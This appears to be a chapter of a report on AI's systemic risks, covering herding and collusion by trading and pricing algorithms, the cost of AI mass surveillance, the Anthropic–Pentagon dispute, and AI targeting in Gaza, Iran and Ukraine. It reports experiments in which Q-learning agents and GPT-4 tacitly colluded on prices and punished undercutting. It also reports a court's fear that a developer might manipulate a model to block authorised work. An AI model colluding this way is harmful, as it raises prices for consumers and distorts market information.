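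The Bank of England is running simulations to see whether AI agents would herd in a sell-off, according to *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026). Members of Parliament had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, which it denied. Breeden said it was working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of an agent's design make herding more likely.

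An early result suggests that AI traders may not always herd. Researchers at the European Central Bank found that language-model agents given identical instructions often formed different assumptions about the market, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. This variety could dampen a sell-off, because some agents would buy while others sold, but the researchers thought the inconsistency might itself be destabilising. It was greatest when economic uncertainty was moderate, so agents might disagree less in a panic.

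People can herd without advanced AI. After war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States in February 2026, hedge funds abandoned similar bets on British government bonds and cut their net borrowing against those bonds by £19 billion, or 21%. The Bank of England found that this amplified price movements but that the market coped. Any extra effect of AI would have to be distinguished from herding that already happens without it.

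By July the authorities were more worried about something else. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that rapid advances in AI had significantly raised the risk from cyberattacks, and also from the hurried software repairs needed to prevent them. (Whether investors have overpaid for shares in AI companies is a separate question.)

### How can pricing algorithms collude without an agreement?

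Automated systems can also harm a market by making prices too stable. Suppose that two petrol stations each earn $100 a day if both charge a high price and $60 if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns $150 a day until its rival responds. If the rival responds with five days of low prices, the undercutter earns $50 more on the first day but $40 less on each of the next five. Both stations are better off keeping prices high, and they can do so without communicating. Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements to fix prices, so it has difficulty dealing with prices that stay high without an agreement.

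Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested in 2020 whether simple programs would discover such a strategy. Two simulated firms chose among 15 prices, round after round, and could remember only the previous round. Each used Q-learning, a method from 1989 in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects, in the long run, from each price in each situation. After every round it updates one entry:

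new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (π + δM)

Here π is the profit it has just earned, M is the best estimate in the table for the situation it now faces, δ is the weight it gives to the next round, and α sets how fast new experience replaces old. The formula has no term for collusion or for a competitor.

With production costs of 1, competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The two programs typically ended up with profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three firms the figure fell to 64%, and with four to 56%. Calvano and colleagues then forced one of the two programs to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to the old level over the next several rounds. High prices alone could have meant that the programs had learned badly, but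 this retaliation would make undercutting unprofitable.

The programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down in a typical experiment, which would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day. The method of learning also matters. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much closer to competitive levels when each program also worked out what it would have earned at the prices it had not chosen.

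Language models don't need such long training, because they start with some knowledge of business. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put two copies of GPT-4 in a similar market. They told each to maximise its long-run profit, showed it past prices and sales, and let it keep notes. They ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and each run lasted 300 rounds. Prices rose above the competitive level with both sets, but were lower with the one that included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. GPT-4's notes often mentioned avoiding a price war, and it tended to charge more when the researchers inserted such a concern themselves.

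The objection about slow learning therefore applies only to the older method. Neither experiment reproduces a market where costs shift, competitors come and go, and each firm uses different software.

Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji introduced some of that disorder in simulations of a financial market. Their Q-learning traders had private information about an asset's value and traded alongside others who bought and sold for unrelated reasons. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and that every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 333 shares, the price rises to $106.67, and each makes about $1,111. If they collude, each holds back and buys 250 shares. Each then makes $1,250, but the price stops at $105, which leaves everyone else with a price further from the share's true value.

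Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that their simulated trading programs learned to hold back in two ways. In calm markets, they punished a rival that traded too aggressively, much as in the pricing experiments. In noisy markets, a program can't tell whether a price moved because of its rival or by chance, so punishment breaks down. Noise is the usual reason for expecting collusion to fail outside the laboratory, but collusive profits survived in the simulations because both programs learned in the same biased way. A program that traded aggressively and happened to lose money would rate aggressive trading poorly and rarely try it again, so both became too cautious. This second mechanism depends on traders using similar learning methods, so real markets with more varied software might not show it.

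### Do prices rise in real markets?

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu could not see which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to competitors. Because a station might adopt software for reasons that also affect its profits, they used adoption by other stations of the same brand to help isolate the software's effect.

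A 2020 working paper found that petrol stations with local competitors raised their profit margins by an average of 9% after adopting pricing software, while stations without competitors saw no increase. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise is about 2 cents. The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted.

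Better demand forecasts would have helped the isolated stations too, so forecasting can't easily explain this pattern. The delay also fits programs that take time to learn. But Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted pricing software and never saw the algorithms. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have shown that prices can also rise without collusion when one seller's software reacts faster than another's, because the slower seller knows that a price cut will win it few customers. This rival explanation predicts higher prices when only one seller has fast software, so it fits the online pharmacies they studied better than the petrol stations.

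An extra 2 cents a litre is not a systemic risk. Collusion among traders could be worse, because traders who hold back make market prices less informative, and pension funds, companies and governments use those prices to make other decisions. Nobody has shown that this happens outside simulations.

Automated trading also has a large benefit in lower trading costs. The New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes in stages in 2003, which let Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld compare shares before and after the change. Algorithmic trading increased, and the cost of trading large companies' shares fell. Most days have no crash like the one on 6 May 2010, and small savings on billions of trades can outweigh the harm from an occasional brief crash.

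This benefit is least dependable when markets are under the most stress. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied extreme price movements on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009. They found that high-frequency traders on average steadied the price by trading against the movement when a single share moved sharply, but traded with the movement when several shares did so at once.

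## Can AI make it practical to watch a whole population?

Trading firms automated their decisions because computers made each one almost free, and police can automate decisions about whom to watch for the same reason. Until recently, a government that wanted to watch everyone needed an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, one for every 180 or so citizens, and even more informants. It still couldn't follow most people most of the time. In Dafoe's third channel, sensors and recognition software remove that staffing limit.

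### From the camera to the arrest

Watching people gives a state power over them only if it can act on what it sees. Doing so takes five steps, and the work involved in each has changed.

| Step | How people did it | How machines do it | What still gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Officers followed suspects and opened letters | Cameras, phones and apps record everyone | Encrypted messages, places without cameras |
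| Identify | Clerks compared photographs with a card index | Software compares a face or number plate with millions of records in seconds | Poor images, look-alikes |
| Link | Clerks asked other offices for their files | A database joins records that share a name, phone or plate | Wrong entries, offices that won't share |
| Rank | Analysts read the files and chose whom to pursue | A rule or a model scores everyone | Very few real targets, so many false alarms |
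| Respond | Officers questioned and arrested people | Mostly still officers | Staff, courts, public anger |

The first four steps have become cheap. Responding, the fifth, is still mostly expensive, but some responses don't require an officer. By the end of 2018, for example, Chinese authorities had blocked people on official blacklists, such as those who hadn't paid court debts, from buying air tickets 17.5 million times.

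Much of the work of watching a whole population needs no advanced AI. In *What We Know*, a Pew Research Center analysis, Seets (2026) traces automated licence-plate readers to Britain in the mid-1970s, where the authorities wanted them for terrorism investigations. The main changes since then are that there are more cameras and their records are easier to search together.

### What would it cost to read everyone's messages?

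Language models can follow a conversation, which the systems of 2017 could not do. Suppose a person sends and receives 3,500 words of messages a day, or about 5,000 tokens, and their phone records its location every five minutes, which adds another 4,300. A short written assessment of 700 tokens brings the total to 10,000 tokens per person per day.

Willison listed a price of $10 per million tokens of output for Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. Developers normally charge less for text that a model reads than for text it writes, so at that price the monitoring would cost at most ten cents a day per person. At ten cents a day, covering all 340 million Americans would cost about $12 billion a year.

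A government would not need such a good model for everyone. In 2025 developers charged about $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written for small models. At those prices, reading everything would cost about 44 cents per person per year, or $150 million for the whole country. If the small model passed the most suspicious 1% to the stronger model, the total would be about $275 million, compared with the roughly $100 billion the United States spends on intelligence each year.

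A human reader might need 20 minutes for the same material, and so could cover 24 people in a working day. At that rate, reading every American's messages each day would take 14 million readers, about one in twelve American workers.

This estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the messages, which may be harder than analyzing them. Many people use encrypted apps, so a government would need access to their phones or cooperation from the companies that run the apps. The estimate also assumes that the model is accurate, but even a very accurate system makes many mistakes when it searches a whole population.

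### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Suppose that cameras scan ten million faces a day and that 1,000 of these belong to people on a watchlist. The software recognises 95% of the people on the list. Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, is 0.1%. The police then get 950 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. In general,

share of alerts that are correct = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

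where p is the share of scanned people who are on the list, h is the hit rate and f is the false-positive rate. Here p is only one in 10,000, so just 8.7% of the alerts are correct, although the software is right about 99.9% of innocent people. If an officer needs ten minutes to check each alert, the city needs about 230 officers who do nothing else.

The police could require a second match from another system with the same accuracy. If its errors are independent of the first system's, the false alerts fall from about 10,000 to ten, and 19 officers can check all the remaining alerts. The benefit shrinks quickly if the second system repeats some of the first one's false matches.

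| Second match | True alerts | False alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| Independent errors | 903 | 10 | 99% |
| Repeats a tenth of the false matches | 903 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| Repeats half of the false matches | 903 | about 5,000 | 15% |

Real errors are rarely independent, because they often have the same cause. A man whose brother is on the watchlist will resemble his brother in both systems. If the police have put the wrong person's photograph on the list, a second match will confirm the mistake. A human check isn't independent either if the officer has already seen the computer's answer. Douglas MacMillan and colleagues at the Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police had arrested people after a face match with no other evidence connecting them to the crime.

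The cause of the errors also affects who suffers from them. If the errors were random, someone scanned daily would have a 31% chance of at least one false match in a year. If they depended entirely on a person's face, the same 10,000 people would set off an alert every day.

A longer watchlist causes more innocent people to be flagged. Suppose an innocent face has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given entry. With 1,000 entries, the software would flag 0.1% of innocent passers-by, as in the example. With 100,000 entries it would flag 9.5%, and with a million it would flag 63%. The police could require a closer resemblance, but they would then miss more of the people they are looking for.

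The best software misses far fewer people than the example assumes, at least with good photographs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition for the US government, reported in 2018 that the best algorithms failed in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, down from 4% in 2014. By 2025 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.07% in a NIST test with 12 million people. But NIST usually compares miss rates at a setting that allows false matches in 0.3% of searches for people who aren't in the database. At that rate, ten million scans would produce 30,000 false alerts.

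Street cameras rarely take pictures as good as police file photos. In a NIST video test published in 2017, the best algorithm recognised about 94% of passengers at an airport boarding gate, but only 36% to 87% of people at a sports venue, depending on the camera's position. In 2019, NIST found that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Two systems could therefore easily misidentify the same innocent person.

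False alarms restrain the police only where courts, voters or the press hold them accountable for their mistakes. A government that doesn't mind detaining innocent people can act on every alert.

### Has surveillance reduced protest in China?

The police in Xinjiang, a region of western China with a large Muslim population, came close to watching a whole population. Their database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combined records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app in 2019 and found that it directed officers to investigate lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door. According to internal documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017.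 Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention.

This is the best evidence for Dafoe's claim about the AI of 2017, because it happened that year and damaged a whole society. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because much of the platform consisted of shared databases and simple rules, and the authorities needed huge numbers of police and officials to carry out the visits and detentions.

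In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tried to isolate the effect of face recognition. They combined almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest. Local authorities bought more face recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

Showing that the purchases worked was harder, because the police bought the most face recognition where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which makes protest more or less likely but doesn't depend on police budgets. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of face recognition than in other places.

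They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. Areas that invested in face recognition may have differed in other ways that also discouraged protest, and news reports miss the protests that censors hide. Still, the study covers ordinary face recognition from around 2017, the kind of AI Dafoe had in mind. Repression may also have helped pay for better AI, since companies produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning such a contract.

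In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance depends less on technology than on the Communist Party's organisation, its police and a network of informants that may include around 1% of the population. If he is right, a government that bought the same cameras without building such an organisation would gain much less control.

In June 2022, however, officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 bank customers red, which kept them off public transport and out of public buildings. Many had been planning to protest because rural banks had frozen their savings. A few officials with access to a database did what would once have taken many police. But the public was angry enough that the authorities punished five officials.

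### What can American agencies already search?

The United States has no single system like Xinjiang's, but its agencies can search a great deal of data that others have collected. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, is the leading seller of licence-plate readers and has more than 100,000 cameras in the country by Seets's count. That count comes from a map that volunteers maintain, and the true number is probably higher, since SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* notes that Flock doesn't publish the number and that the volunteers' lists are likely to be incomplete.

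Each camera photographs every license plate that passes, and the combined records can show where a car has been over days or weeks. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Maine explains that Flock stores readings from police and private customers on its own servers and lets police search them nationwide. This makes it much easier for one office to get another's records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) investigated a case in which an official in Johnson County searched records from 83,345 cameras at once to look for a woman who had had an abortion.

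Local police have used this arrangement to run searches for immigration agents. Denver's police ran more than 1,400 for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to logs described in Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*. A city can forbid its own officers to do this, but if it shares its readings nationally, police elsewhere may still search them for ICE.

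Agencies can also buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with a court brief by the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT, lists many examples. By January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and then follow one of them elsewhere. Another broker sold data from a weather app, a Muslim prayer app and dating apps to the military. ICE and the border agency have also bought location data in bulk.

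The brief argues for one side, but some of its evidence comes from the agencies' own memos and letters. Leaving names out of the data gives little protection. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records.

Some agencies have moved from looking for known suspects to ranking everyone. ACLU and CDT cite an Associated Press investigation by Byron Tau and Garance Burke, who found that the Border Patrol was monitoring drivers across the country and detaining those whose journeys looked suspicious. Drivers can be stopped this way without being on any watchlist.

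Poor data still hinder even determined agencies. In 2025 ICE asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of 1.28 million people, but the IRS could match only about 47,000 of them. In November a federal judge ordered the IRS to stop sharing the data, though the litigation continued.

The police want these systems because they help solve crimes. Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025, according to Seets. 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?* reports that police in Elk Grove, California, linked their licence-plate readers to 866 arrests, 536 recovered vehicles and 93 missing-person cases that year. The article includes material from a camera maker, and neither set of figures shows how many cases the police would have solved anyway. But a city that removed its cameras would probably find fewer stolen cars. Officers have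 also used the cameras to stalk former partners, and several police forces have investigated such abuse.

### Why did Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out?

Purchased data were central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department had used Claude since 2024. In January 2026 it asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

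Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's reasons in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

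The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. Officials also objected that a technology company should not control what the military does.

Both sides could be right about the law if they meant different things by mass surveillance. Tapping everyone's phones without a warrant is illegal, but analysing records bought from brokers is largely legal, so a contract for all lawful purposes would allow it. In *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that in a democracy, neither the Pentagon nor a company was well placed to make these rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the dispute had more to do with personalities and politics than with policy.

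On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that this label lets the government exclude a company whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

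OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. After criticism, the two amended it on 2 March to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the first version mentioned only "private information", which would not have covered data that anyone can buy. Critics quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) still worried that the government could change the policies the contract relies on.

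Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorised work (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive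 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

Anthropic's refusal could not keep AI out of the Pentagon while a competitor was ready to sign. The competition that holds down prices also makes such refusals less effective, and an agency could run an open-weight model without asking any developer. But Anthropic's refusal drew attention to purchased data, which OpenAI's amended contract explicitly covers.

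### When does surveillance become systemic?

Surveillance becomes systemic when people can no longer organise an opposition, which can happen while the risk to any one person is still small. Suppose that n people must plan a strike in secret, that the police identify each of them beforehand with probability p, and that finding one exposes the rest, because phone records show whom they met. The chance that the plan survives is

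(1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, a group of ten survives 90% of the time, a group of 100 survives 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost never does. Few people would then try to organize, so the police would make few arrests, and the country might look freer than it is.

The formula exaggerates the danger to groups that split into small cells, and it doesn't apply to protests that need no secret planning. In November 2022, people in Shanghai, Beijing and other Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns despite the many cameras. The police later used phone data to find some of them, but the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. Surveillance seems to work better against people who are starting to organise than against a large crowd that has already gathered.

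Surveillance can also change behaviour without any arrests. Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism, which remained legal to read, fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much data the US National Security Agency was collecting.

One practical test of surveillance is whether people can still organise against it, and Americans can. Some cities have dropped Flock's license plate readers as immigration enforcement has intensified, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* reports that in a YouGov survey of 20,000 people, 46% opposed the cameras in their communities and 38% supported them, a reversal from the year before. Candidates campaigned against the cameras in the 2026 midterm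 elections, and members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate or ban them.

Nobody in Xinjiang could have run such a campaign in 2017. The difference comes much more from courts, elections and a free press than from the technology, and a government can weaken those institutions faster than a country can take down 100,000 cameras. American police have already used the network to look into political activity. EFF found that 19 agencies had run dozens of searches related to the No Kings protests against President Trump.

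## What changes when AI selects targets and directs force at scale?

Even in Xinjiang, where the police could search a whole population's records, it took huge numbers of officers to detain people. AI could make force depend less on people too, and it could do so in three ways:

- AI proposes targets, and people decide whether to attack them.
- An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack.
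- A government uses armed machines against its own citizens, in place of soldiers who might refuse.

### From scattered records to a ranked list

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. The software company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can ask for a list of all the enemy's missile batteries, for example, ranked by importance. Maven also finds the unit best placed to attack each one and suggests weapons and a route. After an attack, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

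Software that combines evidence from many databases can easily count one old observation twice, which can create false confidence. Suppose one in ten buildings near a base is a command post. A satellite image shows a guarded gate at one building, and an old file describes the site as military. Each clue is six times as common at command posts as at other buildings. If the clues are independent, the odds that the building is a command post rise from 1:9 to 36:9, a probability of 80%. But if the file's author was just describing the same gate, the second clue adds nothing and the probability is only 40%.

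A longer list also leaves less time to check each target. Suppose that 100 analysts work 12 hours a day and a careful check takes two hours, so they can check 600 targets a day. Of the targets on the list, 2% are mistakes, such as a clinic listed as a barracks, and a careful check catches 90% of those. (All these figures are invented.)

| Targets a day | Targets checked | Mistakes on the list | Mistakes caught | Mistakes attacked |
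|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 600 | 600 | 12 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 20 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| 3,000 | 600 | 60 | 10.8 | 49.2 |

The software is equally accurate in every row, but mistaken attacks rise almost eightfold when the list grows from 600 to 1,000 targets, because nobody checks the extra 400. In practice, analysts would probably rush every check instead of skipping some, which would help only if most mistakes were easy to spot. Commanders could also hire more analysts or attack fewer targets, so the harm depends on their choices as well as the software.

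### Israel's systems in Gaza

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a system called the Gospel produced 100 in one day in 2021. The Gospel recommends buildings as targets, while another system, Lavender, rates how likely individuals are to be militants.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about the army's AI targeting system of that name. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. They also said the army knew that about 10% of these were errors, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

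If those figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. One officer working eight-hour days could approve the whole list in about five weeks at 20 seconds per person, but would need more than nine years at half an hour per person.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute while the records are secret. The officers also said that their superiors had allowed them to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant. People set that rule, and attacks that followed it would have killed many civilians even if the list had been perfectly accurate.

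### Did AI cause the strike on the school in Minab?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, by the White House's count. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, who has a commercial interest in the claim, said there were more than twice as many strikes a day as in earlier conflicts of this scale (Fox News, *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*).

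On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and Iranian state media give a higher figure. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

They largely agree on how the school became a target. It had once been part of a naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and satellite images showed a play area by 2017. It was still on an American target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*).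 The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Just Security, a website on law and national security, also traces the strike to outdated target coding.

AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Iran is disputed. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes sources who blame the analysts who built the target lists over many years. The sources said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site that it had probably listed long before. But Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that a Pentagon investigation found AI-assisted targeting had contributed.

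Reports also conflict on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helped identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. Albergotti describes it as summarising documents.

Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India), and the head of its British business said it is up to militaries to decide how they use such tools (MyJoyOnline). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

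The false record was almost certainly a human failure, and the United States has made such mistakes without AI. In 1999 its bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had relied on outdated maps. At Minab, AI may have changed the chance that somebody would catch the error in time. Three sources told CNN that the military's targeting platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that they had ignored the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). Commanders who can plan 1,000 attacks in a day have more reason to hurry, but this was a planned attack on a fixed site, so they could have postponed it.

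Better software could also have prevented the strike. Albergotti notes that a simple internet search could have revealed the school. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The automation that lengthens target lists could also check them if someone paid for it. But Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, so they don't get them.

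The targeting system doesn't seem to depend on any one model. In October, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). By then, a government legal brief had shown that the Pentagon was using Grok, Elon Musk's model, in Project Maven (Outlook India, *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*).

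Of the three uses of AI, only proposing targets has reached systemic scale. The United States and Israel have each used it in a major campaign, and a fault in one shared database or one hurried procedure can affect thousands of attacks. The system at risk is the set of checks that civilians depend on in war. The evidence that these checks had become a formality is stronger for Gaza, where it comes from the officers' account, than for Iran, where Minab is the only mistaken strike that reporters have traced in such detail.

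### How autonomous are the drones in Ukraine?

A person's role in an attack can already be very small. Palantir's representatives told the defence publication Janes that parts of its platform could be automated so that a person only approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon (Rouzovan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). An autonomous weapon would attack without that approval.

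Such weapons are older than modern AI. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot down missiles on its own. Israel's Harpy drone, from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. These weapons work because very few harmless objects fly like a missile or transmit like an air-defence radar.

It is much harder to tell enemy trucks and people from civilian ones. Suppose a drone recognises 90% of enemy vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for enemy ones. If it searches a stretch of front line with 20 enemy vehicles and five civilian ones, fewer than 1% of the vehicles it picks out will be civilian. In a town with 20 enemy vehicles and 500 civilian ones, more than a third will be civilian. A weapon reliable enough for the front line may therefore make too many mistakes to be used for policing a city.

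Most of the AI on Ukrainian drones only guides the drone to a target the pilot has chosen. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres of a flight, when the pilot needs it most. With AI guidance, the pilot picks out a tank on the screen and the drone then steers itself into it. Because a person still chooses the target, this is not an autonomous weapon.

Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15%, a unit needs about seven drones for each hit, and at 75% it needs little more than one. (These are estimates from the battlefield, not results of controlled trials.)

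Despite this advantage, AI-guided drones were rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI and produced around two million drones in all. In July 2025 Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits, enough for less than 1% of the 4.5 million small attack drones that Ukraine planned to buy that year. Adoption may have been slow partly because both armies also countered jamming by steering drones through long fibre-optic cables.

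Evidence of greater autonomy is patchier. United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone that way. Ukrainian military intelligence, a source at war with Russia, said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could find and select its own targets. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to let small groups of drones, typically three, coordinate their attacks.

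Amodei has argued that frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. But he also called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might become vital too. His warning doesn't directly apply to a drone's guidance system, because that is a much smaller, narrow AI.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that the biggest change would be in command. Armies are organised into squads, platoons and companies because a human commander can't direct 10,000 soldiers personally. Software might coordinate that many drones and react faster than any human staff. Scharre has also warned of a "flash war", in which two automated forces respond to each other and escalate before anyone can intervene. Nobody has the authority to pause two armies the way the exchange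 halted trading for five seconds during the Flash Crash of 2010.

Autonomous weapons have not reached systemic scale. Ukraine and Russia already use millions of drones, but people still choose most of the targets. That could change faster than most military technology does, because an army can add autonomy to its existing drones by installing new software and a small computer.

### Would machines fire when soldiers refuse?

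In the interview Wiblin and Harris published, Dafoe said that many authoritarian governments had fallen because the army was unwilling to fire on citizens. Autonomous weapons could remove that protection if their chain of command included no human.

Research on uprisings supports his first point. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They think one reason is that soldiers are more likely to side with a large, peaceful crowd. Sharon Erickson Nepstad compared three nonviolent uprisings that succeeded with three that failed, and concluded that defections from the security forces made the most difference.

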